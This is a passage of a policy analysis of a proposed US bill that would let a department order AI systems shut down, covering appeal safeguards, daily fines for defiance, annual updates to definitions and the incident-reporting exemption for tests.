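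The greatest harm would come from a mistaken shutdown order. Under the bill, the secretary would have to consult two other senior officials, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress, and the company could go to court. In June, by comparison, Howard Lutnick acted through an unpublished letter. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) therefore overstates the power in the bill when it presents it as letting the government shut down AI on a whim. But the order would stay in force during an appeal to the secretary, and the appeal would fail automatically if the secretary did not answer within five days. Hospitals or banks that relied on the system could suffer before a judge heard the case, though the bill requires the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules.

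The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would take in more than the maximum fine each day it left the system on, so the fine alone might not persuade the largest companies. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

The department would have to update the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could use that power to include unreleased models. But it could not change the definition of an incident, which contains the exemption for tests. Only Congress could do that, preferably before it passes the bill, which has no expiry date. A short amendment could require companies to report any incident that harms outsiders, including one that begins in a test.
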